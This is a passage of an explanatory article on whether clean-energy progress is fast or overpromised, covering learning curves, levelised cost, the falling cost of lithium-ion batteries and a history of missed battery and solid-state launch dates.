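# Is clean-energy progress reliably fast, or do promised breakthroughs keep failing to arrive? The record of energy technology forecasts

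## What does "fast progress" mean, and how is it measured?

Energy technology forecasters estimate what solar panels, batteries, reactors and similar devices will cost, when new kinds will reach the market, and how much of each the world will build. Governments base climate policy on these estimates, and investors use them to decide where to put their money. Some past estimates were far too pessimistic, and others were far too optimistic.

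Batteries provide examples of both fast progress and delayed breakthroughs. In 2026 the average lithium-ion battery pack, meaning the cells plus their casing, cost $117 per kilowatt-hour of storage, 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Solid-state batteries replace the flammable liquid that carries lithium ions between the electrodes with a solid, and developers promise that cars using them will go further on a charge and catch fire less easily. In August 2026, Pasternack's *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* described the two leading American developers as still working with a pilot production line and test vehicles, one of them after 15 years. Car makers keep naming the year when customers will be able to buy a car with a solid-state battery, and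 "those years keep moving" (Hawkins, *Solid-State Production Timelines*, 2026).

### Two views of the record

Rupert Way and J. Doyne Farmer, researchers at the University of Oxford, hold that the costs of clean technologies fall regularly enough to forecast. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), they and two co-authors argue that most energy-economy models have underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated what they would cost. Their own method passed backtests on more than 50 technologies, which compared forecasts made from the data available at a past date with what happened. Applying it to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, they conclude that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil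 fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change.

Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy at the University of Manitoba, thinks the computer industry has distorted people's sense of how fast technology normally improves. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Smil compares the growth of transistor density, once about 46% a year, with slower gains elsewhere. American corn yields have risen 2% a year since 1950, steam turbogenerators gained about 1.5% a year in efficiency over the twentieth century, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Smil puts most gains in energy, materials and transport at between 1.5% and 3% a year, and most declines in cost in the same range. In an earlier essay, *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* (2008), Smil recalls that promoters of nuclear power said in the early 1970s that fission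 would supply all American electricity by 2000. Smil's book *Invention and Innovation* criticises technological hype more generally, and a review in American Affairs describes its aim as deflating hopes of a utopia just around the corner.

Mark Mills of the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues in *The "New Energy Economy"* (2019) that physical limits leave "no possibility" of a near-term transition away from oil, gas and coal. A silicon solar cell can turn at most 34% of incoming photons into electrons, and the best commercial cells already exceed 26%. A wind turbine can capture at most 60% of the energy in moving air, and commercial machines exceed 40%. Mills concludes that the era of tenfold gains is over.

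The two camps agree that clean-energy technology has become cheaper. Mills grants that wind, solar and batteries all became roughly ten times cheaper, and Smil lists photovoltaic cells among the products that progress in microchips made cheaper. But the camps measure different things. Most of Smil's figures and Mills's limits describe physical performance, which has ceilings, while price can fall long after performance has levelled off. The average solar module sold for $81.62 per watt in 1976 and $0.26 in 2019, according to *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies* (Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein, 2021). That is a 314-fold drop, or about 12.5% a year for 43 years. If the cells of 1976 converted only 5% of sunlight, better conversion would account for about a fivefold drop, and nearly everything else would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and thinner margins. Mills's physical limits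 are real, but they can't be used to predict where the price will stop falling.

Mills has a stronger case about the energy system as a whole, where the mix of fuels can barely change even as solar panels become very cheap. In 2019 oil, gas and coal still supplied 84% of the world's energy, down from 87% two decades before, while wind and solar supplied about 2%.

"Progress" can also mean either that a product already on sale, such as a lithium-ion pack, gets steadily cheaper, or that a product nobody can yet buy, such as a car with a solid-state battery, reaches the market. Existing products get cheaper through thousands of small improvements in factories that already have customers. To bring a new product to market, developers must solve particular problems in the laboratory and then again on the production line, and a single unsolved problem can hold up the launch. A trend line fitted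 to past prices can help forecasters estimate how quickly an existing product will get cheaper, but not when a new one will arrive, because a product that has never been sold has no prices to fit.

### Capital cost, levelised cost and price

Capital cost is the up-front cost of a plant or device, usually stated per kilowatt for things that produce power and per kilowatt-hour for things that store energy. It is easy to misuse. A commentary in Greentech Media criticized a well-known comparison of solar and nuclear costs for setting the price of the solar module alone against the full installed cost of a reactor. A watt of nuclear capacity also yields about three times as much energy in a year as a watt of solar. Mills makes the opposite kind of mismatch by leaving out the power station needed to burn the gas. In his comparison, $1 million of solar panels yields about 40 million kilowatt-hours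 over 30 years, while $1 million spent on a shale rig yields enough gas for over 300 million.

Levelised cost of electricity avoids some of this trouble. It is a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it produces, both discounted so that a dollar or a kilowatt-hour twenty years from now counts for less than one today. Glenk and colleagues stress that, when properly calculated, it is the break-even price at which an owner who sells every unit recovers all costs, including taxes and a normal return for lenders and shareholders.

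Suppose a plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt to build, produces 2,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each year for 25 years, and costs nothing to run. At a discount rate of 5%, its levelised cost is about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10%, it is about 5.5 cents. If the discount rate stays at 5% but the plant produces 3,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each year, it is about 2.4 cents.

These effects can be large. Glenk and colleagues found that the installed price of onshore wind turbines fell by only about 9% with each doubling of cumulative capacity between 1983 and 2019. The levelised cost of wind power in Germany and California fell by about 40% per doubling between 2010 and 2019. The periods differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but much of the gap arose because longer blades kept turbines turning in weaker winds and cheaper finance reduced the cost of each unit of electricity.

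Mills is right that levelised cost treats a plant in isolation and leaves out the storage, backup and transmission that a grid needs when the wind drops. It also rests on guesses about fuel prices, discount rates and how often the plant will run. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler partly answers this criticism in *Nobody knows the future of energy* (2026), arguing that levelised cost is the relevant figure for a developer choosing what to build, and that intermittency is a problem for the grid. His argument supports levelised cost as a guide to which plants developers will want, but not as a measure of what a whole electricity system costs, and the dispute between Mills and Way's group is largely about whole systems.

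The price buyers pay can also differ from what manufacturers spend, and most of the long data series record prices. Stefan Reichelstein and a colleague, Sahoo, used the accounts of about a dozen solar manufacturers for 2008 to 2013 to estimate the price at which the firms would have broken even. Actual prices were below that level for nearly the whole period because Chinese firms had greatly expanded their factories during a recession. But manufacturing costs were also falling faster than the older trend, so selling at a loss explains only part of the fall in prices.

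The average battery pack price rose 5% in 2026, a figure that Kothari notes in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* includes transport and tariffs. It rose 16% in North America and fell 4% in Europe. The overall increase did not come from manufacturers becoming worse at making batteries. The base-year price also differs between editions of the survey behind these numbers, which the research firm BloombergNEF runs. The 2025 price is $108 in BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) but $111 in the 2026 reports, so comparing the 2026 price with the earlier figure gives a rise of 8%.

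### Wright's law

The standard formula for cheapening is Wright's law, the empirical rule that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve one starts. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

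learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.322, then 2^(−0.322) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%, the classic figure for solar modules. Some authors call this an "80% learning curve", which can be confusing because a 90% curve means slower progress than an 80% one.

At a 20% learning rate, ten doublings of cumulative production reduce cost by 89%, to 0.107 (0.8^10) of its starting level. Those doublings require cumulative production to grow 1,024-fold, which is possible for a product first made in tiny quantities but not for one that the world already makes in bulk.

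The formula doesn't include time, so converting it to a yearly rate requires knowing how fast production is growing. If cumulative production grows 25% a year, each year's cost is 1.25^(−0.322), or 0.93, times the previous year's. Cost therefore falls about 7% a year, and the ten doublings take 31 years. The table gives the yearly fall in cost for other cases. The learning rates of 9% (wind turbines) and 39% (solar modules since 2008) are the lowest and highest that Glenk and colleagues found for equipment prices.

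| Growth of cumulative production per year | Learning rate 9% | Learning rate 20% | Learning rate 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 25.1% |

The top row is close to the case Smil describes. A technology with a healthy 20% learning rate gets only 1.6% cheaper a year if its cumulative output grows 5% a year, as it might in an established industry. So some of the difference between cost declines of 2% and 12% a year may come from how fast output grows rather than how well engineers learn.

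Under the rival rule, Moore's law for costs, cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. When production grows at a steady rate, both rules give the same cost curve, so they are hard to tell apart using historical data. The difference matters for policy because buying panels today makes future panels cheaper under Wright's law, while under Moore's law a government could wait and get the same price reduction.

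Learning rates are rough estimates. Earlier studies of solar modules found rates from 10% to 40%, and Glenk and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the studies used different years. They also cite a finding that the choice of currency alone can shift the estimate by up to 16 percentage points.

### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and announcements

People quote four kinds of statement about the future as if they were predictions. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, so it can be judged by the outcome. *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (Energy-Storage.news, 2025) reported BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast that pack prices would fall 3% in 2026. They rose 5%, so the forecast was wrong.

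A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, so it should be judged less strictly than a forecast. Dessler compares successive projections of American electricity from the US Energy Information Administration. The 2023 and 2025 editions assumed that President Biden's climate subsidies would continue, the 2026 edition assumed their reversal, and the projections differ sharply. A reader who counts the 2023 edition as a failed forecast is partly faulting it for not anticipating an election result. The cost forecasts in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* are partly forecasts and partly scenarios. They carry probabilities, but they are conditional on deployment, so they describe how far costs would fall if the world built a given amount.

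In 2021 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, told Congress that her department would work to cut the cost of clean hydrogen by 80% before 2030. Missing a target like this is a failure of policy or engineering, but it is a failure of forecasting only if someone also said they expected to meet it.

An announcement is what a company says it will build. *BYD says its new solid-state EV battery tech is nearly ready* (Campbell, 2026) reports one from the Chinese car maker BYD. Companies know more about their production lines than outsiders do, but they also want to reassure investors and worry rivals, and plans are easy to revise. It makes sense to trust an announced date less the more often the same firm's earlier dates have slipped.

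A forecast can be wrong about date, cost or quantity. Wrong dates are the usual complaint about new products, but whether a date was wrong depends on what counts as arrival. Chinese firms have already begun shipping "semisolid" battery cells, and Pasternack points out that the definition of "solid state" is loose. A forecaster who promises cars with solid-state batteries by some year should say whether the batteries can contain a little liquid and whether one expensive model counts. Quantity errors are common in official projections. In 2008 the Energy Information Administration projected that coal-fired generation in the United States would rise, but it began falling almost at once.

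Under Wright's law, a forecast that gets production wrong also gets cost wrong. Suppose an analyst correctly puts the learning rate at 20% but expects cumulative production to grow 5% a year when it actually grows 25%. The analyst forecasts a 21% fall in cost over 15 years, but the actual fall is 66%, so the forecast cost is more than twice the actual cost.

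## Have promised battery breakthroughs kept failing to arrive?

Most of the famous promises in battery history missed their dates, and some of the batteries never arrived. Several of the goals were still met, usually by makers of ordinary lithium-ion cells who took a different approach. Thomas Edison complained in an 1883 interview that work on the storage battery brings out a man's "latent capacity for lying", but he began developing one himself in 1899.

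### From Edison to the California mandate

Edison's battery had nickel and iron plates in an alkaline solution instead of lead plates in acid. He meant it for electric cars, which in 1900 still competed with petrol cars on roughly equal terms. He put it on sale in 1903, but cells leaked and lost capacity, and the next year he stopped production to redesign them. The improved version reached buyers in 1909, a few months after Ford launched the Model T, when most car buyers wanted petrol. It lasted well, and mines, railways and delivery firms bought it for decades, but it cost far more than a lead-acid battery and worked badly in the cold.

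Exxon's lithium battery of the 1970s ran into a problem that solid-state developers are still trying to solve. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company, paired lithium metal with titanium disulfide, a material whose layers take in and release lithium ions. Exxon showed large cells at an electric vehicle show in Chicago in 1977 and sold small ones for watches. But when such a cell recharges, the lithium settles back unevenly and grows whiskers that can reach the other electrode and short-circuit the cell. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the fire brigade threatened to bill the laboratory for the special chemicals it used on lithium fires. Oil prices fell in the early 1980s and Exxon dropped the project.

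Moli Energy, a Canadian firm, sold a rechargeable lithium metal cell for mobile phones but had to recall it in 1989 after a phone caught fire in Japan. Sony avoided this problem in 1991 by storing the lithium inside carbon instead of using lithium metal. Pasternack notes that Sony first used these lithium-ion cells in its Handycam video cameras.

In 1990 California's air regulator ordered the largest car makers to ensure that zero-emission cars made up 2% of their sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. A few months later Chrysler, Ford and General Motors formed the US Advanced Battery Consortium, partly with federal money. Its long-term goal was a battery that stored 200 watt-hours per kilogram, delivered 400 watts per kilogram, lasted ten years and 1,000 charging cycles, and was priced under $100 per kilowatt-hour. An expert panel told the regulator in 1995 that advanced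 batteries would not be on sale before 2000 or 2001, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. It later loosened the 2003 rule as well. General Motors leased out about 1,100 of its EV1 electric cars, at first with lead-acid batteries, then took them back and crushed most of them.

Battery cars passed 10% of new-car sales in California around 2022, almost twenty years late. The consortium's price goal has also been met. A hundred dollars in 1991 is worth roughly $240 now, so the average 2026 pack, at $117, costs about half that goal. The consortium first backed nickel–metal hydride and two lithium designs, one with a solid polymer electrolyte, but lithium-ion batteries met the price goal instead.

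### Promises since 2009

IBM started its Battery 500 project in 2009 to build a battery that would take a car 500 miles on one charge. It chose lithium-air, in which lithium reacts with oxygen from outside, so the car needn't carry the oxygen. In 2012 its researchers hoped for a full-scale prototype in 2013 and commercial batteries by about 2020. A Toyota executive said lithium-air batteries, with five times the energy for the same weight, could follow several years after 2020, according to Autoblog (2013). But the oxygen compounds that form as the cell discharges attack its electrolyte and carbon electrode, and cells failed after too few cycles. IBM gave up on lithium-air without building a car battery. In 2021 Lucid began selling a lithium-ion car with an official range of 520 miles.

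In November 2012 the US Department of Energy set up the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research, a hub led by Argonne National Laboratory, with $120 million and the goal of a battery with five times the energy at a fifth of the cost within five years. After five years the hub had produced laboratory prototypes and some startups, but no such battery. When the department renewed the funding in 2018, the hub's leaders had replaced the goal with a more general programme of designing materials from the bottom up. Lithium-ion makers have since beaten the cost target on their own, but nobody has come close to the energy target in a car.

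Envia Systems, a Californian startup, announced in early 2012 a cell that held 400 watt-hours per kilogram, well above any car battery then on sale. General Motors signed a contract with Envia for batteries for a car that would go 200 miles on a charge. According to the journalist Steve LeVine's 2013 account in Quartz, GM's engineers could not reproduce Envia's figures, and a key anode material turned out to come from a Japanese supplier. GM cancelled the contract. Three years later it launched the Chevrolet Bolt, with a range of 238 miles and conventional lithium-ion cells from LG.

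In 2014 the Israeli startup StoreDot showed a phone battery that charged in about 30 seconds, and planned to sell it in 2016. In 2017 it said a phone that charged in five minutes would arrive in 2018. Neither went on sale, and StoreDot turned to cars. In 2024 the Swedish car maker Polestar used StoreDot's cells to charge a prototype from 10% to 80% in ten minutes. By then larger companies were also working on fast charging, and BYD now sells cars that charge from 10% to 70% in five minutes, as Johnson (2026) reported in *BYD is 'leading' the solid-state battery race*.

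In 2017, John Goodenough, who later shared the Nobel Prize for the work behind lithium-ion batteries, and the physicist Maria Helena Braga described a battery with a glass electrolyte. Goodenough was 94. Their university said the battery had at least three times the energy density of lithium-ion. They proposed that lithium left a lithium metal anode and settled on the cathode as lithium metal. In a published comment, the battery researchers Daniel Steingart and Venkat Viswanathan objected that this would release no energy, because the lithium is in the same chemical state on both sides, so any voltage had to come from another reaction. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, took on the technology in 2020 and hoped to have it ready for commercial use in two years. No product has followed, and there is little reason to expect one unless the objection is answered.

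### How a solid-state cell works

In a lithium cell, ions travel through the electrolyte from the cathode to the anode during charging and back during use. Developers of solid-state cells replace the usual liquid electrolyte with one of three main kinds of solid. Toyota, Samsung SDI and the Chinese battery maker CATL use sulfides, which are soft and conduct ions well. QuantumScape, an American developer that Volkswagen backs, uses a ceramic, and its rival Factorial uses a polymer.

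Developers of solid-state batteries solved the problem of slow ion movement some time ago. Toyota's 2012 prototype used a solid electrolyte that conducted ions about as well as a liquid one, according to *Toyota shows off all solid state lithium superionic conductor based prototype battery* (2012), and the company said production cost was the main remaining obstacle.

The larger potential benefit is that a solid electrolyte might make lithium metal safe to use again. Graphite, the usual anode, needs six carbon atoms to hold one lithium ion, so a lithium metal anode stores about ten times as much for its weight. The whole battery gains much less, because the anode is only one component. If graphite makes up a quarter of a cell's weight, replacing it with lithium at a tenth of the weight makes the cell 22.5% lighter and increases its energy per kilogram by 29%. That would raise the 250 watt-hours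 per kilogram that Pasternack gives as the ceiling for typical cells to about 320. QuantumScape reports 301 for its cell, and Factorial reports 391 for its own. Such gains would give car buyers a useful increase in range, but they wouldn't fundamentally change the car.

### What has held it up

Lithium filaments are the oldest problem. In 2005 Charles Monroe and John Newman, two American engineers, calculated that a stiff enough solid should stop them from growing, which encouraged many developers. But real solids contain flaws, and lithium pushes into cracks and along the boundaries between grains until it reaches the other side. Kimani (2026), in *Did Scientists Just Solve The Biggest Mystery Holding Back Solid-State Batteries*, described two studies of the cause. One traced failures to pressure inside the cell that cracks the electrolyte, and the other to electrical imbalances that make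 lithium start growing. Kimani thinks this turns a mystery into an engineering problem. That may be right, but engineers would still have to solve it at a price car makers will pay.

The next difficulty is keeping the layers in contact. A liquid electrolyte wets the electrode's surface, but a solid one touches it only where their bumps meet. Electrodes also swell and shrink with each charge, opening gaps between the layers that ions cannot cross. Toyota's president, Koji Sato, called durability "the biggest challenge" in October 2023, saying that repeated charging causes cracks between the electrodes and the electrolyte. Toyota had been working on this since 2013 with Idemitsu, an oil company that makes solid electrolytes from sulfur by-products.

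Researchers can keep the layers together by squeezing the cell, and laboratories often apply several megapascals. On a cell measuring 10 by 30 centimetres, 5 megapascals is equivalent to a load of about 15 tonnes. A test rig can supply that, but in a car the plates and bolts needed to hold the pressure would add back much of the weight saved by using lithium metal.

Sulfides react with moisture in the air to form a poisonous gas. Green Car Reports noted that factories have to handle the material in an extremely dry environment, and that Toyota found it hard to make its sulfide both dense and flexible.

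### Fifteen years of dates

Toyota has given the longest series of dates for solid-state batteries. In October 2011, Autoblog relayed a Japanese report that Toyota's prototype could be ready for sale between 2015 and 2020 (Autoblog, 2011). By March 2013 the company was aiming for around 2020. In July 2017 a Japanese newspaper reported that the first car would arrive in 2022, according to The Star (2017), and that December Toyota (2017) said it was aiming for the early 2020s. In 2019 its research chief hoped to show a solid-state battery to the public by the Tokyo Olympics, Motor Authority reported.

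Toyota built a test car in June 2020, and in July the executive Keiji Kaita told Automotive News that limited production was on track for 2025. In August the company drove a test car with licence plates. Toyota Times, the company's own magazine, later reported that the tests had shown the batteries wore out quickly. Toyota then planned to put the batteries in hybrids first. Toyota (2023) announced a breakthrough in durability, dropped the hybrid plan in favour of fully electric cars and moved the date to 2027 or 2028. Kaita, by then in another post, said in late 2025 that Toyota was "sticking on the schedule", according to Electrek.

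Between March 2013 and September 2023, Toyota's planned launch date slipped by about seven and a half years, from 2020 to the turn of 2028, or about eight and a half months for every year that passed. In September 2023 the launch was still more than four years away. At that pace, each year would bring it only about three and a half months closer, and the first car would not arrive until the late 2030s. This is a crude estimate, and there are reasons to think Toyota will do better. The date has held for three years, and in January 2026 Idemitsu decided to build a large pilot plant for the electrolyte and began construction (Idemitsu, 2026). The plant is stronger evidence than a press release because companies commit that kind of money much less freely.

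QuantumScape told investors in 2020 that it would begin commercial production in 2024, and Volkswagen hoped to have solid-state batteries ready for production by 2025. Mobility Engineering's *Can Solid-State Batteries Commercialize by 2030?* cites a Reuters report that by January 2024 Volkswagen was in talks with a French rival, Blue Solutions, because of QuantumScape's delays. QuantumScape has an accumulated deficit of more than $3.9 billion, and production is now due to begin in 2027 through a partnership with Honda, as Hively (2026) reported in *Honda has a new partner for the advancement of solid-state battery technology*.

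Other developers gave up. In 2017 Fisker, an American electric car startup, promised solid-state cells that would give a car a 500-mile range and charge in one minute, but it had dropped the programme by 2021. Dyson, the vacuum cleaner maker, bought the battery startup Sakti3 in 2015 for an electric car that it cancelled in 2019.

One forecast from those years has held up. In 2020 Panasonic, which was developing batteries with Toyota, said solid-state batteries would not arrive until the later part of the decade, while Toyota was promising them for 2025.

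### The position in late 2026

Loosely defined, the first solid-state cars arrived in 2011, when Bolloré, the French group behind Blue Solutions, put cars with a solid polymer electrolyte and lithium metal anodes into a Paris car-sharing scheme. The polymer conducts well only when hot, so the cars had to keep their batteries warm while parked, and few other makers adopted the design. The design also didn't eliminate the risk of fire. In 2022 two Paris buses with these batteries burned, and the operator temporarily withdrew 149 others.

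Chinese makers already sell cars under the "solid-state" label, but Gasgoo's *All-Solid-State Batteries* (2026) pointed out that none of those sold in 2026 has an all-solid battery. Their cells contain 5% to 15% liquid. A Chinese national standard that took effect in July 2026 separates "all-solid" from "semi-solid", which should make future claims easier to check.

Dates for all-solid-state cells now cluster around 2027, but the companies mean different things by them. Samsung SDI plans to begin mass production at Ulsan in South Korea in the second half of 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (2026). The Korea Daily's *Solid-State Battery* (2026) reported that the first customers will be makers of humanoid robots and very expensive cars, because few others could afford the cells. CATL has moved to trial production of 20 ampere-hour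 cells, according to Johnson's *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries* (2026), while many cells in today's electric cars hold more than 100 ampere-hours.

| Company | First production or car | Larger scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDI | Second half of 2027 | Not given | Gasgoo |
| BYD | First car in 2027 | Around 2030 | Johnson, The Korea Daily |
| CATL | Small-scale production in 2027 | Around 2030 | Johnson |
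| QuantumScape, with Honda | Production in 2027 | Not given | Hively |
| Toyota | First car in 2027–28 | Later, no date | Toyota |
| LG Energy Solution | Early 2029 for cars | Not given | The Korea Daily |
| SK On | 2029 or later | Not given | The Korea Daily |

China's industry ministry and six other agencies have set 2030 as the target for the first large-scale use of all-solid-state batteries (Popa, 2026, *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030*). The Taiwanese company ProLogium is building a plant at Dunkirk in France that should make 0.8 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2028, enough for about 10,000 cars, and 12 gigawatt-hours by 2032.

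Battery makers are generally less confident than car makers. Robin Zeng, CATL's chairman, rated solid-state technology at four on a scale where nine means ready for mass production, and thinks it very unlikely that a million cars will have solid-state batteries before 2030. CATL's manufacturing chief, Ni Jun, puts large-scale sales at least five years away. CATL leads the market for the batteries that solid-state cells would replace, so it has a motive to play down the new cells, but it is also spending heavily on them.

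LG's timelines for solid-state batteries conflict. Its North American president, Robert Lee, expects them in smartphones "probably a decade before" cars, according to *The company that just opened America's newest battery plant* (Popa, 2026). But LG plans to mass-produce them for cars in early 2029, which would have required them in phones by around 2019. Lee's remark sounds like an engineer's expectation, while the schedule sounds like a company target.

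Some Chinese specialists also doubt the benefits. Wang Deping, chief scientist at the car maker FAW, warned that an all-solid-state battery can cause extreme damage if it does overheat. Ouyang Minggao of the Chinese Academy of Engineering has told consumers not to wait, because electric cars are already good and cheap.

### From the laboratory to the factory

Tim Holme, QuantumScape's co-founder, told Pasternack that a headline about a laboratory's battery of the future appears about once a week and that "approximately zero of those have come true". Holme competes with the people behind those headlines, but there are good reasons why so few laboratory results become products.

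A car battery has to meet targets for energy, power, life, safety and cost at the same time, and improving one often worsens another. Thicker electrodes hold more energy, but ions take longer to cross them, so the cell charges more slowly. Lithium metal adds energy but shortens the battery's life. If a promising cell had a 70% chance of meeting each of the five targets, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all, though one impressive result can be enough for a scientific paper.

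A battery's cycle life is especially easy to overestimate. A cell that loses 0.1% of its usable lithium in each cycle has 37% left after 1,000 cycles. To keep 80%, a common standard for cars, it can lose only about 0.02% per cycle. Researchers often unintentionally hide such losses by putting far more lithium and electrolyte into a test cell than a commercial cell could carry.

The next set of failures comes from making cells larger. Researchers usually begin with a coin cell, which looks like a watch battery, then move to a flat pouch and finally to a full-size cell with many stacked layers. Lee said small formats reach good energy density, but with very large ones "most companies are struggling". A simple model of flaws explains why. Suppose the electrolyte averages one fatal flaw per 1,000 square centimetres. A coin cell with one square centimetre of electrolyte works 99.9% of the time,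 so the laboratory may never notice the problem. A 20 ampere-hour cell needs about 5,000 square centimetres if each square centimetre stores 4 milliampere-hours, and its chance of having no flaw is e^(−5), or 0.7%. For 99% of these cells to work, the factory would have to cut the number of flaws about 500-fold, to one per 50 square metres. A car with an 80 kilowatt-hour pack would need more than a thousand of these cells.

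Hawkins argues that the gap between what companies claim and what reaches cars has so far tracked the difficulty of scaling up manufacture, not cell chemistry. Every company in his comparison has working cells in a laboratory or test vehicle, but none yet runs a very large production line. He is mostly right, though problems of chemistry and manufacture are not entirely separate. A flaw in a material may do no harm until the cell is large, and Toyota's 2020 test car showed that its cells wore out too soon, even before mass production became an issue.

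Car makers then test the cells for years, usually receiving early samples first, then cells made in higher volume, and finally cells from the production process itself. QuantumScape expected to deliver its higher-volume samples in 2025, with production-ready cells to come later. An analyst in Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Will 2027 be the year of the solid-state electric vehicle battery?* says new cells take four to six years to get through this process, and thinks the solid-state developers are about halfway through. If so, first cars in 2027 and larger volumes around 2030 are plausible. By the same estimate, Toyota was unlikely to be selling solid-state batteries by 2025, because it had only just put its first test car on the road in 2020.

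A cell that passes every test still has to find buyers. Zeng distinguishes three stages, technology, product and business, and puts solid-state cells less than halfway through the first. They also have to compete with lithium-ion batteries, which keep improving. Cheap lithium iron phosphate batteries are now common in electric cars even though they store less energy than other lithium-ion types, which suggests that many buyers care more about price than range.

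### Is the failure constant?

The older cases are a mix of failures and late arrivals. IBM's lithium-air battery, Envia's cell and the glass battery failed, or look as if they have. Edison's battery came late. The consortium's price, California's sales share, IBM's 500-mile range and GM's 200-mile range also came late, through a battery that none of them had planned for. Forecasters who doubted the particular inventions were usually right, but those who doubted that electric cars would go far enough at a low enough price were wrong. For a government or a buyer, range and price often matter more than whether a particular invention succeeds.

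It is still unclear whether StoreDot and the solid-state developers will succeed. Twenty years of development is long but not unusual. Goodenough's group described lithium iron phosphate in 1997, and it took more than two decades to become common in cars. Toyota began its solid-state research in 2006. By that comparison, its early announcements were too optimistic in expecting a battery in about ten years, but reasonable in expecting one eventually.

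A list like this one can't give a failure rate, either. Journalists report bold claims far more often than modest ones, and companies benefit from making them, since announcing first can raise a share price and bring in orders, as Gasgoo observed of the Chinese car makers. The boldest claims are also the most likely to fail, because they require the most improvements at once. In *The World of Potemkin Solid-State Batteries*, LeVine pointed out that Toyota, usually a secretive company, had been advertising solid-state breakthroughs since 2012, which is one reason its missed dates are so well known. Successes drop off the list because people forget they were promised. Toyota used nickel–metal hydride batteries in the Prius from 1997, and few people now remember them as a promise that came true.

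Estimating a real failure rate would require recording every announcement when a company makes it and checking them all later. The dates in the table above would be a small start. Five of the seven fall due by the end of 2028, as does ProLogium's first 0.8 gigawatt-hours. A fair check would count a date as met only if customers can buy the product and its cells are all-solid under a standard like China's. Prototypes on test tracks and additional pilot lines would not count.

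## How did lithium-ion batteries become so cheap in the meantime?

While the developers of new batteries were missing their target dates, the makers of ordinary lithium-ion cells cut prices by about 12% a year for three decades. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) puts the price of a cell, in 2021 dollars, at roughly $5,000 per kilowatt-hour in 1991, when Sony introduced the technology, and $101 in 2021. Manufacturers kept the basic design and changed almost everything else.

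### Fast on price, slow on energy

Specific energy, the energy a cell stores per kilogram, improved far more slowly than cost. Frith and colleagues put it at 120 watt-hours per kilogram for Sony's cells of 1991 and about 270 for the best mass-produced cells three decades later. That gain of 2.7% a year is within the range of 1.5% to 3% that Smil gives for most progress in energy and materials. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) gives a faster gain of 4.3% a year, based on the specifications of 1,716 cells. It starts from a lower figure, about 80 in 1991, and has the best cells passing 250 by 2018. Over roughly the same period, a kilowatt-hour of battery capacity became about 50 times cheaper, while the energy stored per kilogram only doubled or tripled.

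Specific energy has also risen in nearly a straight line. Hoekstra and Alkemade (2025), in *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, found that cells gained about 7.4 watt-hours per kilogram each year from 1991 to 2024. That yearly gain was 9% of the 1991 figure but is less than 3% of today's, whereas price kept falling by similar percentages and so halved every five or six years. People who expect fast progress can therefore point to the price of batteries, which has fallen greatly for car buyers since 1991, while people who doubt it can point to their weight, because aircraft designers still lack the much lighter batteries they need.

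Ziegler and Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to settle how fast lithium-ion battery prices had fallen. Earlier studies had found learning rates from 14% to 30%. They traced 25 price series back to their original sources, separated the common cylindrical cells from the rest and corrected for inflation. They found that prices fell 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, and that the learning rate was 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. The average energy technology in their comparison got 4.8% cheaper a year.

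They also tried counting energy density, the energy stored per litre, as part of what a buyer gets. On that measure, the price fell 17% a year. The calculation treats doubling the density as equivalent to halving the price, which they present as a first approximation. That may be fair for a phone, but the owner of a storage site in a field has much less reason to pay for compact cells.

Extrapolating even this steady trend could produce large errors. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the price data behind earlier studies, the projected date for reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour, in 2018 dollars, ranged from 2009 to 2027. Cells for electric cars averaged $79 in 2025, or roughly $60 in 2018 dollars, so they had fallen below the $75 mark by then, but towards the late end of the range. Some simple extrapolations were therefore much too optimistic.

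The best-known survey of prices for whole battery packs is BloombergNEF's. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) reports that the survey's average fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. That is a fall of 16% a year, somewhat faster than cell prices fell in the older data, probably because electric-car packs in 2010 were a new product that a few firms made in small numbers.

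### Where the savings came from

A price series can't show which changes made cells cheaper, so *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) uses an equation for the cost of making one standard cell, the 18650, a cylinder 18 millimetres across and 65 long. The equation includes the quantity and price of each material, the share of output that passes inspection and the size of the factory. The estimated cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000 to about $210 in 2010–2015.

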